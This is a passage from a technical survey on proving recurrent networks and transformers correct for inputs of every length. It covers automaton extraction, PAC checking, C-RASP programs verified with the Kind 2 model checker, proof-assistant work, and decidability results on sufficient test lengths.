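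Weiss and colleagues had a similar result with a GRU trained on balanced brackets mixed with letters. The network classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. The first automata that L* produced were correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. After depth 8, the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Extraction from the same network never got past depth 2 when random sampling replaced the search. They write that such cases are "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect scores on large test sets.

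In an extended version of the paper, which has the same title, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) applied the method to 180 two-layer LSTMs and GRUs with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500. The networks had been trained on random languages whose automata had 5 or 10 states. For every network with a perfect test score, the extracted automaton agreed with the network on all the sampled strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. Extraction was much harder for networks that had learned their language imperfectly. L* built ever larger automata to reproduce their irregularities and often ran out of time.

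Networks that count cause the same problem even when they are correct, because no finite automaton recognizes the language a^n b^n. The method extracted a series of growing automata from an LSTM trained on this language, and they were approximately correct up to n = 20 when the 400-second limit ran out.

Later researchers adapted the approach to other settings. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract automata from networks with very large or infinite alphabets. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies queries to transformers. Equivalence queries are again the intractable part.

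### When a proof about the automaton applies to the network

Proving a property of a finite automaton is routine, since a program can examine every state. But the proof applies to the network only if the automaton and the network accept the same strings. Weiss and colleagues point out that their procedure does not guarantee this, even when it stops because it has found no more conflicts. The procedure uses a single hidden state in each region to determine where that region leads, and other hidden states in the same region may lead elsewhere.

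An experiment in the extended version shows how much an accepted automaton can differ from its network. The software normally makes many regions at the first split and tries some random strings before it accepts an automaton. Without these precautions, it accepted automata that were far too small. For LSTMs with a hidden size of 500 and ten-state languages, the accepted automata had 1.7 states on average and agreed with their networks on only 55 percent of test strings, although the networks had perfect test scores.

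To prove that the network agrees with the automaton on strings of every length, one would have to prove three things about the regions. The network's initial hidden state must lie in the region for the automaton's start state. At every hidden state in a region, the network must give the same verdict as the automaton gives in the corresponding state. Each symbol must take every hidden state in a region, not just the sampled one, to the region for the automaton's next state. The agreement then follows by induction over the string.

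For an automaton with ten states and three symbols, the last condition consists of 30 questions about a single step of the network. Jacoby and colleagues pass feed-forward questions of this kind to their verification tool. Omlin and Giles proved the corresponding conditions for networks they built from automata, whereas Papazov and colleagues had to assume that their extracted machines were complete. For LSTMs and GRUs, the tool would also have to handle sigmoid and tanh gates, and Jacoby and colleagues left those networks for future work.

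Without such a proof, an extracted automaton is still useful for finding errors. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a procedure that learns an automaton from a network and uses a model checker to look for strings that violate a given property. The procedure then "pumps" these counterexamples, repeating part of each string to get longer ones that may reveal the underlying fault. If the network itself gives the wrong answer on any of these strings, that proves it has an error.

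### Probably approximately correct checking

In *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, Mayr and Yovine (2018) use random strings to answer equivalence queries, which means the answers are no longer certain. The resulting automaton is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with confidence 1 − δ, it disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of strings from a chosen distribution.

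L* may propose many automata before one passes, and each test is another chance for a bad one to slip through. The sample therefore has to grow with each proposal. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the number of strings for the i-th proposal as

(i ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

An automaton with an error rate above ε passes a test of this size with probability at most δ/2^i. These probabilities sum to at most δ over all proposals. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first test needs 3,689 strings and the tenth needs 9,927.

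Mayr and colleagues run the learning algorithm directly on the network's errors, the strings it accepts although the property forbids them, so they also avoid extracting an automaton for the whole network. If the algorithm returns an automaton that accepts nothing, then with confidence 1 − δ, errors make up at most a fraction ε of the distribution. If the automaton accepts at least one string, the network certainly violates the property, because L* creates an accepting state only after the network has made an error on an actual string. The automaton then also describes what the errors have in common. The property can be non-regular, such as balanced brackets, or even be defined by a second network.

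The algorithm might never finish on a network that counts, so Mayr and colleagues limit the number of states in the automaton it builds. If the last automaton still disagrees with some of the sampled strings, a weaker bound applies. With one disagreement among the 3,689 strings above, their formula raises the error bound from 0.1 percent to about 0.32 percent.

An empty automaton is no better evidence of correctness than an ordinary random test, and both provide little evidence about much longer strings. By the 3/N rule, about 3,000 strings without an error give the same bound, and here the first proposal alone requires 3,689. The method's advantage is that it can find and describe errors.

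### Short proofs of a minimum accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove a minimum accuracy rather than perfect correctness. They trained small transformers, with one attention layer and no other hidden layers, to output the largest of K numbers. K is fixed for each network, so the proofs do not cover inputs of every length.

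As with the 4-bit adders, an exhaustive test is a proof, and it gives the exact accuracy. With 64 possible numbers, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, sequences when K = 4, and about 10^36 when K = 20. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works, which mechanistic interpretability aims to provide. In this case, the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output.

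A simplified example shows how this shortens a proof. Suppose the attention score of a number is three times its value, K is 4, and the largest number exceeds the next largest by g. Then the largest number receives at least

1 / (1 + 3e^(−3g))

of the attention, which is 87 percent for g = 1 and 99.3 percent for g = 2. One calculation covers every sequence with the same two largest values, so about 2,000 cases replace 16.8 million.

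The resulting bound is looser because the calculation assumes that all three other numbers are as close to the largest as possible, which is rarely true. If 87 percent is not enough to guarantee the right output, the proof has to count every sequence in that case as a possible error, even if the network gets nearly all of them right.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise in the weights. Small, patternless deviations can't be summarized, so a short proof has to use the worst case for each one, and the errors accumulate. Nearly right weights therefore also cause difficulty in a task that involves no counting.

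In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later applied the idea to networks that combine two elements of a finite group. For the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, their proof ran three times as fast as checking all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they had trained.

### How large the networks were

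The largest networks in these studies are small by current standards, and size counts differently for each method.

| Method | Largest trained network | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant inference | about 220 units, at most 8 of them with memory | up to 20 steps (180 on a smaller network) |
| Reachable polytopes | 7 recurrent units | 110 steps |
| Automaton extraction | two layers, hidden size 500 | all lengths, but only if the automaton matches the network |
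| PAC checking | no fixed limit, since it only runs the network | strings from a chosen distribution |
| Compact proofs | one attention layer | one fixed length |

A network's total size is a poor guide to whether invariant inference can handle it. The network with eight memory units has roughly 5,500 weights, nearly all of them in layers without memory, and the method failed on most questions about it even at three steps. Automaton extraction works with far larger hidden states because its difficulty depends mostly on how complicated the network's behaviour is. Extraction was harder for some LSTMs with 50 hidden units than for those with 500, because the smaller ones had learned their languages less well.

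These studies date from 2017 to 2024, and scale is still a problem. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) still list scalability as an essential criterion for any verification method, because networks can have millions of parameters. The trained binary adder of Papazov and colleagues (2026) comes closest to being proved correct for every length, but it has only 891 trainable parameters.

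## Transformer programs checked by a model checker

Invariants are hard to find among thousands of trained weights but often easy to find in a short program. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) therefore verify programs in C-RASP, a small language of counting and comparison rules that closely matches what transformers can compute. Their software can prove that two such programs agree on every string, or return a string on which they differ. Nobody has yet carried one of these proofs over to the weights of a trained transformer.

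### Attention and counting

A transformer turns each symbol of its input into a vector and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, every position computes a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The transformers discussed here are causal, which means a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

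Attention can count without a hidden state. Suppose a signal is 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. If all the attention weights are equal, the average at position i is the number of opening brackets so far divided by i. The average for closing brackets has the same denominator, so the network can compare the two counts by comparing the averages, without keeping a running total that could drift. But one extra bracket changes an average by only 1/i, so longer strings need higher precision.

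C-RASP is a language with counts but no vectors. It is a descendant of RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. A C-RASP program is a list of rules, and each rule has a value at every position of the string. For some rules the value is true or false, and for others it is a whole number. The expression #X is the number of positions, up to and including the current one, where X is true. The program accepts a string if its last rule is true at the last position.

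The Dyck-1 program of Jiang and colleagues has four rules. With l for an opening bracket and r for a closing one, they are

- L := #l
- R := #r
- V := L < R
- D := (#V = 0) and (L = R)

L counts the opening brackets so far, and R counts the closing ones. V is true wherever R is greater than L, and D is true if V has never been true and L equals R. The table shows the program running on a balanced string and an unbalanced one.

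| String | Symbol just read | L | R | V | #V | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llrr | l | 1 | 0 | false | 0 | false |
| | l | 2 | 0 | false | 0 | false |
| | r | 2 | 1 | false | 0 | false |
| | r | 2 | 2 | false | 0 | true |
| lrrl | l | 1 | 0 | false | 0 | false |
| | r | 1 | 1 | false | 0 | true |
| | r | 1 | 2 | true | 1 | false |
| | l | 2 | 2 | false | 1 | false |

Both strings contain two brackets of each kind. In lrrl the third symbol makes V true, and #V can never return to 0, so the program rejects the string. The toy network in the first section used its second number, d, for the same purpose.

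The version of C-RASP that Jiang and colleagues use can also test the position (for example, whether it is even) and count over a fixed window of recent positions. It still cannot express parity, which a two-state automaton can recognize.

### What connects the programs to transformers

Yang and Chiang showed in 2024 how to compile any program in basic C-RASP, which excludes the position rules, into an equivalent causal transformer, as *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) recounts. The transformer uses ordinary softmax attention with equal weights and needs one layer for each level of nested counting. The Dyck-1 program needs two layers because #V counts the results of comparing other counts. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), the compiled transformer accepts inputs of any length.

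Whether transformers can run every C-RASP program depends on their numerical precision. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes C-RASP as equivalent to transformers that use a fixed number of bits outside attention and a number of bits inside attention that may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If the precision inside attention is also fixed, transformers can express only what a weaker fragment of C-RASP can. That fragment defines only regular languages, which exclude Dyck-1, the language of balanced brackets of one type. A transformer running in a fixed number format therefore fails on some sufficiently long bracket sequences, as a recurrent counter does.

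These results concern what transformers can express. In 2025, Xinting Huang and colleagues proved a theorem about learning, which guarantees that an idealized learner will generalize to longer strings if the language has a C-RASP program. Jiang and colleagues describe the converse, that transformers generalize this way only on languages with C-RASP programs, as a conjecture. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that programs in C-RASP with position rules translate into the idealized transformers used in this theory, but that no translation back is known.

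The theorem gives no bound on the amount of training data, and its learner does not use gradient descent. Real training can fail on languages that have short programs. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols. On majority (deciding which of two letters is more common), accuracy was 100 percent at the training lengths and 97.7 percent at 101 to 150 symbols. On D_2 (the language of balanced brackets nested at most two deep), accuracy was 82.5 percent at the training lengths and 66.8 percent on the longer strings.

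### Counts as running sums

To check a C-RASP program, Jiang and colleagues translate it into Lustre, a language for embedded control software. A Lustre variable is an endless stream of values, one for each time step. The expression pre(X) gives the previous value of X, and A -> B means A at the first step and B at every later one. The count #V becomes two streams:

N = if V then 1 else 0

C = N -> pre(C) + N

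N is 1 wherever V is true, and C is the running sum of N. Most other rules translate almost word for word. The translated program reads the string one symbol at a time and keeps the counts as its memory. It therefore works like the recurrent networks in earlier sections, so induction over the length of the string applies again.

Lustre streams never end, so the translation represents a string by adding an end marker after its last symbol and then repeating a filler symbol forever. To compare two programs, the software gives both the same stream and uses Kind 2, a model checker for Lustre, to try to prove that they give the same verdict whenever a string ends. Kind 2 relies on SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. If the proof succeeds, the programs agree on every nonempty string. If Kind 2 finds a violation, it returns the stream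 that causes it, and the software converts that stream back into a string. Kind 2 may also find no answer, since the general question is undecidable, as the next section explains.

Suppose a second program has #V ≤ 1 in its last rule instead of #V = 0. The string rl is a counterexample to the two programs being equivalent. V is true only at its first symbol and the counts are equal at the end, so the second program accepts rl and the original rejects it.

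Now suppose that the last rule is

D' := (L + 2#V = R).

It looks quite different from D, but the two programs agree on every string. The proof uses the invariant R − L ≤ #V.

*Base case.* Before the first symbol, all three counts are 0.

*Step.* If the next symbol is l, R − L falls by 1 and #V does not fall, so the invariant still holds. If the next symbol is r, R − L rises by 1. When the new difference is positive, V is true, so #V also rises by 1 and the invariant holds. When the new difference is zero or negative, it cannot exceed #V, because #V is never negative.

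If #V is 0, both rules reduce to L = R. If #V is 1 or more, D is false. D' is false too, because R is at most L + #V, which is less than L + 2#V.

Agreement between the two programs would not be enough as the induction hypothesis. With L = 0, R = 3 and #V = 1, both programs reject, but after one more r the counts are 0, 4 and 2, and only the second program accepts. No string produces those starting values, and the invariant rules them out. A model checker has to find such extra facts by itself.

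### Searching for programs

Jiang and colleagues also built software that writes C-RASP programs from examples. It starts with a program and makes small random changes to one rule at a time. It scores each program, penalizing misclassified strings most heavily, then unused rules and program size. For each language, they generated 1,000 examples of up to 100 symbols, half of them in the language. They used 800 for the search and held out the other 200. Each task had a limit of 300 seconds.

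On 13 of the 18 languages in the main comparison, the search alone found a program with no errors on the training or held-out strings. On Dyck-1, its program scored 99.75 percent on the training strings and 99.5 percent on the held-out strings, which is one error in 200. On D_2, its program classified every held-out string correctly but misclassified about two of the 800 training strings, so it was wrong despite its perfect held-out score.

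The method is called simulated annealing because it sometimes accepts a worse program to escape a dead end. With the published settings, though, any worse program loses at least 100 points, so the search accepts it with probability below e^(−100), which is effectively never. This may explain why the search reached only 93 percent on a language as simple as "contains at least one a".

The researchers then combined the search with Kind 2 in two ways. In the first, called minimization, they supply a correct reference program and the software looks for a smaller one that accepts the same language. Kind 2 checks each proposal against the reference, and any counterexample is added to the samples for the next search. In the second, called constraint learning, they supply labelled examples and a partial specification. The program has to fit the examples, and Kind 2 has to prove that it accepts nothing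 the specification forbids.

The table shows selected results. The times are seconds of search plus seconds of verification.

| Language | Held-out accuracy before verification | Minimization: rounds | Minimization: time | Constraint learning: rounds | Constraint learning: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's only, even length | 100% | 4 | 1.0 + 10.0 | 1 | 15.5 + 8.3 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.5% | 21 | 27.7 + 41.7 | 12 | timed out |
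| a^n b^n c^n | 100% | 22 | 88.7 + 42.4 | 2 | timed out |
| D_2 | 100% | 27 | 63.9 + 90.8 | 11 | 68.5 + 48.2 |
| D_3 | 98.0% | 12 | timed out | 15 | timed out |
| D_12 | 98.0% | 22 | timed out | 17 | timed out |

Minimization succeeded on 15 of the 18 languages. It timed out on D_3, D_12 and PT-12, which belongs to a family of languages whose strings must contain certain letters in a given order. Constraint learning timed out on the same three and on Dyck-1, a^n b^n c^n, PT-3 and Tomita 4 (strings without three a's in a row). Kind 2 itself was quick, taking about two seconds per round for Dyck-1.

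Dyck-1 took 21 rounds, each one pass through the loop of search and verification. Jiang and colleagues report that the search quickly found correct programs that were not yet minimal, so some rounds may have ended in a successful proof, after which the search continued for a smaller program. They also do not say that every rejected program had fitted all the samples, so the count does not show that 20 programs fitted every sample and were still wrong.

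Jiang and colleagues write that accuracy is 100 percent on all inputs in both applications. For minimization, this follows from the proof of equivalence. In constraint learning, however, Kind 2 proves only that the program accepts no string outside the partial specification. Unless that specification is complete, the examples are the only evidence that the program accepts every string it should.

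A proof of equivalence to a reference program does not show that the reference program is correct. Jiang and colleagues describe their majority language as the strings with at least as many a's as b's, but the printed reference program accepts those with at least as many b's as a's. Their program for "contains at least one a" tests for a b. If Kind 2 received these versions, its proofs are valid but apply to different languages from the ones described. Swapping the two letters does little harm here, but Kind 2 would not have detected a more serious mistake in a reference program either.

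### Programs extracted from trained transformers

The search does not involve a transformer. One could compile a verified program into a transformer, and the proof would carry over if attention were precise enough, but the result would be a constructed network like the hand-built LSTM. Proving something about a trained transformer requires a program that provably computes the same function as the transformer's weights.

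Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small transformers that they trained in the ordinary way. They first translate each transformer into a language called D-RASP. The program has a separate variable for each path through the network, so it grows exponentially with the number of layers. The translation is exact, but only if the network's layer normalization, which rescales each vector, acts as a fixed linear function.

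The second step simplifies the program by removing parts that hardly affect the output, making the normalization linear and replacing learned matrices with simple ones where it can. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The program for a one-layer network trained on the same task went from 56 lines to three.

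The transformers were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 150. When they generalized to the longer strings, program extraction succeeded for the algorithmic tasks and for 9 of the 14 formal languages. It failed on every task where they did not generalize. This supports the idea that transformers that generalize often contain a short program.

The program for D_4, brackets nested at most four deep, has four lines. The first computes the relative frequencies of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its frequency is 1 divided by the length, the same amount that each bracket adds to the frequency of its type. The network can therefore test whether fewer than four brackets are open by checking whether the frequency of opening brackets minus that of closing brackets is less than four times the start marker's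 frequency. It allows a closing bracket if any bracket is open, and the end of the string if none is.

The program has no counterpart to #V and needs none, because the network only predicts next symbols in legal strings. The D_4 recognizer that Yang and colleagues write in C-RASP does have a rule for past violations.

Huang and colleagues prove that one fragment of D-RASP, with rounded values and certain restrictions on the weights, defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP. A program in this fragment could therefore in principle go to Kind 2. But three gaps would remain between such a proof and the trained network:

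- Real layer normalization is only approximately linear.
- An extraction counts as successful if the program gives the same predictions as the network on at least 90 percent of random test strings. The two can therefore disagree on one string in ten, and strings of more than 150 symbols play no part in the test.
- Some lines still contain learned functions. The researchers inferred the D_4 rules above from the behaviour of one such function on 11 sample inputs.

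Automaton extraction from recurrent networks has the same difficulty. For transformers, a proof would have to bound the effect of everything the simplification removed, for inputs of every length.

### Proofs in Lean, Rocq and Isabelle

Kind 2 and its solvers are large programs, and a bug in them could produce a false proof. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle reduce this risk, because a small kernel checks every step.

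At least one group has used a proof assistant to prove statements about neural networks for inputs of every length. Bahrami, Zucchini and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq*, study simplified biological neurons that send out pulses. With a single input, the neuron's state is one number p, its potential, which starts at 0 and changes according to

p_t = w x_t + r p_(t−1).

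The input x_t is 0 or 1, w is the input weight, and r is a leak factor between 0 and 1. When p reaches a threshold τ, the neuron fires and the next step omits the term r p_(t−1). The neuron is therefore a very small recurrent network.

One theorem is that if w is at least τ, the neuron repeats its input with a delay of one step, however long the input is. The proof is by induction. An input of 1 takes p to at least τ, so the neuron fires and its potential does not carry over. An input of 0 leaves p at 0, so there is no potential to carry over. A second theorem is that with a smaller w, the neuron can never fire twice in a row.

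Like El-Naggar and colleagues' result for bracket counters, the theorems hold for all weights that meet the stated conditions. These neurons were not trained. Earlier researchers had checked similar circuits in Lustre with Kind 2, but only for given ranges of the parameters. Kind 2 handles inputs of arbitrary length for C-RASP programs, so Bahrami and colleagues' claim that model checkers do not is too general.

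Most of the recent work uses Lean. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) built a framework that uses one definition of a network both to run it and to prove things about it. They want the network in a proof to match the one that runs, because the two can differ in rounding, file conversion or the treatment of padding. The framework can represent both exact and floating-point arithmetic, but the proofs do not cover the code that runs on graphics processors. It can also import networks from other software, but according to TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the import checks do not prove that a network is correct on every input.

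Lean has also checked a theorem about a recurrent layer for any number of steps. It appears in *RidgeFill* (2026), a paper on faster prompt processing, and bounds how quickly the effect of earlier inputs fades in an idealized layer. If two runs receive the same last m inputs, their final states differ by at most γ^m times the difference before those inputs. When γ is below 1, the effect of early inputs shrinks toward zero as more inputs arrive. The theorem doesn't show that the layer's output is correct, and a counter needs the opposite behavior, because the first symbol must keep its full weight however many follow.

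AI systems now write many such formal proofs. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), language models wrote programs meant to solve every planning problem in a given domain, along with Lean proofs that they do. They succeeded in 12 of 13 standard domains. This is close to what a proof for all lengths requires, but the proofs are about programs rather than neural networks. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) describes automated research that produced Lean-checked theorems about what one layer of attention can express. These theorems do not extend to trained models at scale.

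A person still has to check that a formal statement means what the accompanying text claims. In the attention project, a Lean expert did this. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026), for example, says that Lean verified its claim that scaling cannot fix hallucination, but the theorem it cites only limits how many classes of input a finite-state machine can distinguish.

None of this work proves a trained network correct for inputs of every length. There also seems to be no Lean, Rocq or Isabelle version of the proofs for the counters, adders and LSTMs in earlier sections. Most of them are short inductions, so current AI systems could probably formalize them. This would be useful because several of the printed proofs contain slips. For example, Lean would have rejected Lan and colleagues' theorem for a^n b^m c^(n+m), whose margin of 10^-4 is too tight, and El-Naggar and colleagues'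 incomplete argument for the case b = 0.

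## When testing up to a fixed length amounts to a proof

A finite test can prove a network correct at every length if a theorem guarantees that, if the network makes any errors, it makes one on a short string. For example, testing four strings is enough to determine whether El-Naggar and colleagues' linear bracket counter is correct, and testing a verification set is enough for a recursive program. Researchers have found a sufficient test length for some classes of machines and networks, and have proved that no algorithm can calculate one for others.

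### Finite-state automata

If two finite-state automata with m and n states accept different languages, they differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols.

To prove this, we pool the m + n states of both machines and sort them into groups. At level k, two states share a group if every continuation of at most k symbols is accepted from both or rejected from both. Level 0 has two groups, the accepting and the rejecting states. (With only one group, both machines would accept everything or both would reject everything.) Each new level either splits at least one group or changes nothing. Once a level changes nothing, no later level does either, because each grouping depends only on the one before. There can be at most m + n groups, so the splitting ends by level m + n − 2, and any two states that some continuation distinguishes are in different groups by then.

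Suppose a network is known to behave like an automaton with at most 10 states, and the specification is an automaton with 5. Testing then has to cover only strings of up to 13 symbols. Over a two-letter alphabet there are 2^14 − 1 = 16,383 of these, including the empty string, and if the network is right on all of them, it is right on every string.

The limit can't be lower in general. A one-state machine that rejects everything and a ten-state machine that accepts strings with at least nine 1s first differ on a string of nine symbols, which is 10 + 1 − 2. Anyone who has both transition tables can skip testing strings and follow the two machines in parallel, which for machines with ten and five states involves at most 10 × 5 = 50 pairs of states. Testing is useful when you can run a machine but can't read its transition table, as with a trained network.

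The test is a proof only if a bound on the number of states is known in advance. A 16-state automaton that accepts only the string of fourteen 1s passes all 16,383 tests on strings of up to 13 symbols against a specification that rejects everything. A known bound would also allow exact answers to the equivalence queries in Weiss and colleagues' automaton extraction. For a trained network, the only bound available without further analysis usually comes from the size of its memory. If the hidden state is a single 32-bit number, the network has at most 2^32 states. Comparing it with a five-state specification then requires testing strings of up to 4,294,967,299 symbols, and the number of such strings has more than a billion digits.

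### One counter

A one-counter automaton has a finite set of states and a counter that holds a non-negative whole number. In one step the counter changes by at most 1, and the machine can check whether it is 0. The argument about groups of states no longer works, because the counter gives the machine infinitely many configurations.

Equivalence is still decidable if the automata are deterministic. Valiant and Paterson proved this in 1975, and Böhm, Göller and Jančar showed in *Equivalence of Deterministic One-Counter Automata is NL-complete* (2013) that if two such automata differ, they differ on some string of length at most polynomial in their size. They did not work out the polynomial, to keep the proof simple, so their theorem does not give a specific length to test up to.

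For a related question, Chistikov, Czerwiński and colleagues (2015) proved an explicit bound in *Shortest Paths in One-Counter Systems*. If a one-counter automaton with n states accepts at least one string, it accepts one that is at most 14n^2 symbols long. In some examples the shortest accepted string does grow with n^2, so only the factor of 14 could be improved.

This is enough to compare a deterministic one-counter automaton with a finite-state specification. If the automaton has 3 states and reads one symbol per step, and the specification has 4 states, a machine that runs both in parallel and accepts exactly when they disagree has 12 states and one counter. If they disagree on any string, they disagree on one of at most 14 × 12^2 = 2,016 symbols. There are about 10^607 binary strings of that length or shorter, too many to run. But a program that has the transition tables only needs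 to explore the 24,204 combinations of a state and a counter value from 0 to 2,016.

The number of states also limits how small an error in the weights can be. The toy counter from the first section, which decrements by 1.001, is a one-counter automaton only if its states keep track of the thousandths, and that takes on the order of a thousand states. A test length calculated for a machine with a few states would not cover it.

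Sénizergues proved that equivalence is still decidable for deterministic machines with a stack instead of a counter, but Böhm and colleagues note that the known upper and lower bounds on its difficulty are enormously far apart. Equivalence is undecidable for nondeterministic machines with a stack.

### Two counters and recurrent networks

With two counters, equivalence becomes undecidable even for deterministic machines. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two counters are enough to simulate any computer program. One counter can hold several numbers at once, for instance a, b and c as 2^a × 3^b × 5^c, and the machine uses the other to multiply or divide that value by 2, 3 or 5.

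For any program, one can build a two-counter machine that runs one step of a simulation of the program for each input symbol, whatever the symbol is, and accepts once the program has stopped. This machine accepts some string if and only if the program eventually stops. An algorithm that decides whether such a machine differs from one that rejects every string would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. A formula for a sufficient test length would provide such an algorithm, because one could calculate the length and test every string up to it.

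The result carries over to recurrent networks in exact arithmetic. A ReLU unit with a recurrent weight of 1 can hold a counter c. A second unit can compute max(0, 1 − c), which is 1 if c is 0 and 0 if c is a positive whole number. Other units, with values of 0 or 1, can track the machine's state. Bollig's lecture notes cover the resulting theorem that no algorithm can decide the emptiness problem, which is whether a given recurrent network accepts any input at all. So no algorithm can take the weights of an arbitrary recurrent network and calculate how long the test strings have to be.

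A particular network can sometimes be proved correct even when the general question is undecidable. The evolved network for a^n b^n c^n has two counters, and Lan and colleagues proved it correct with a short induction. With rounding, the general question becomes decidable in principle, but the input length up to which one would have to test is the one calculated above, which is useless in practice.

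### Length complexity

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) defines the length complexity of a class of functions as the smallest N such that any two different functions in the class differ on some string of at most N symbols. The paper applies this definition to the class of all functions with a description of size c or less. For automata with at most c states, N is at most 2c − 2, which is the earlier bound with m = n = c.

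Such an N exists for every c. There are only finitely many descriptions of size c or less, every pair of different functions has a shortest string on which they differ, and N is the length of the longest of these strings. Calculating N, or any number above it, is another matter. Chen and colleagues prove that an algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for every c exactly when equivalence is decidable. Both halves of the proof are short:

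- Suppose an algorithm gives a sufficient length for every c. To decide whether two functions are equal, run both on all strings up to that length.
- Suppose an algorithm decides equivalence. To find N, go through all pairs of descriptions of size c or less. For each pair that is not equivalent, try longer and longer strings until the two functions differ, which must happen eventually. N is the greatest length this takes.

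Context-free grammars describe nested structures such as programming languages, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of them whether they generate the same strings. So although a sufficient test length exists for grammars of each size, no algorithm can calculate one for every size.

A learner that sees the correct label of every string up to length N and chooses the simplest function that fits them finds the right function. No learner that sees only shorter strings can guarantee this for every function in the class. When simplicity means a short description, this is the MDL principle with the requirement that the function fit the data without error. Finding the simplest function is usually intractable, as Lan and colleagues found with Dyck-2. The learner also can't tell when it has finished unless it has an upper bound on c. Even if it knows the target language is finite, the language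 could contain a string longer than all the examples.

For some C-RASP programs, Chen and colleagues derive how the sufficient length grows. With one level of counting, their programs accept a binary string of length n if

a × (number of 1s) − b × n − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers of absolute value at most T. A length proportional to T^2 is enough. If d is 0, it is easy to see why. Each program then has a threshold of (b/a)n for the number of 1s. Two different fractions with denominators of at most T are at least 1/T^2 apart, so after T^2 symbols the two thresholds differ by at least 1, and some whole number of 1s satisfies one program but not the other. For a restricted class with two levels of counting and h comparisons in the first level, the sufficient length is at most T raised to a power proportional to h. These results leave out constant factors, so they don't give an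 actual number of symbols.

### C-RASP and Hilbert's tenth problem

For unrestricted C-RASP programs with two levels of counting, Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length. They start from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution.

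A polynomial equation can be broken down into a list of simple ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x × y = z. A string represents a solution through its letter counts, so the value of x is the number of x's. Constants and sums are easy, because a program can compare counts directly. For a product, the program accepts strings of the form

x^n (z^n y Z^n Y)^m

with Z and Y as additional letters. With n = 2 and m = 3, the string is xx followed by three copies of zzyZZY. It contains 2 x's, 3 y's and 6 z's.

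The program can compare running totals, but it cannot measure the length of a block. It checks that y and Y alternate, and that each kind of letter occurs only where it should. At every y, the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's. At every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's so far must be equal. Together these conditions force every block of z's and every block of Z's to have length n, so the total number of z's is n × m.

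The full program reads one such segment for each simple equation, with a separator between segments, and checks that each variable has the same count in every segment where it occurs. (The printed formula compares neighbouring segments even if a variable is not allowed in one of them, which would force its count to be 0. Comparing only the segments that contain the variable fixes this.) Yang and colleagues also show that two levels of counting are enough, by converting any C-RASP program into a two-level program that accepts at least one string if and only if the original does.

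So no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one input. Equivalence is undecidable too, because a program accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to one that rejects everything. By the theorem of Chen and colleagues, there is then no computable sufficient length. This is why the model checker Kind 2 sometimes finds neither a proof nor a counterexample. The Dyck-1 program of the previous section has two levels of counting, so even a class of programs that simple has no computable sufficient length, although that section proves two of its members equivalent in a few lines.

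The theorem also applies to two-layer transformers if the precision inside attention can grow with the logarithm of the input length, because these are equivalent to C-RASP programs. According to Yang and colleagues, Sälzer and colleagues had earlier proved emptiness undecidable for two other kinds of idealized transformer. Emptiness is decidable if each attention step selects a single position, though deciding it takes an extremely large amount of computation.

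### Bounds for one and two layers

This result doesn't apply to the restricted two-level programs of Chen and colleagues because those programs can't use constants. They can't express a condition such as "at most four more opening than closing brackets", so they can't recognize bracket sequences of limited nesting depth.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, avoid it differently. They study limit transformers, idealized models that accept inputs of any length, and require every function inside the network to change gradually. Yang and colleagues point out that simulating C-RASP seems to need sudden jumps, for instance to tell equal counts from almost equal ones.

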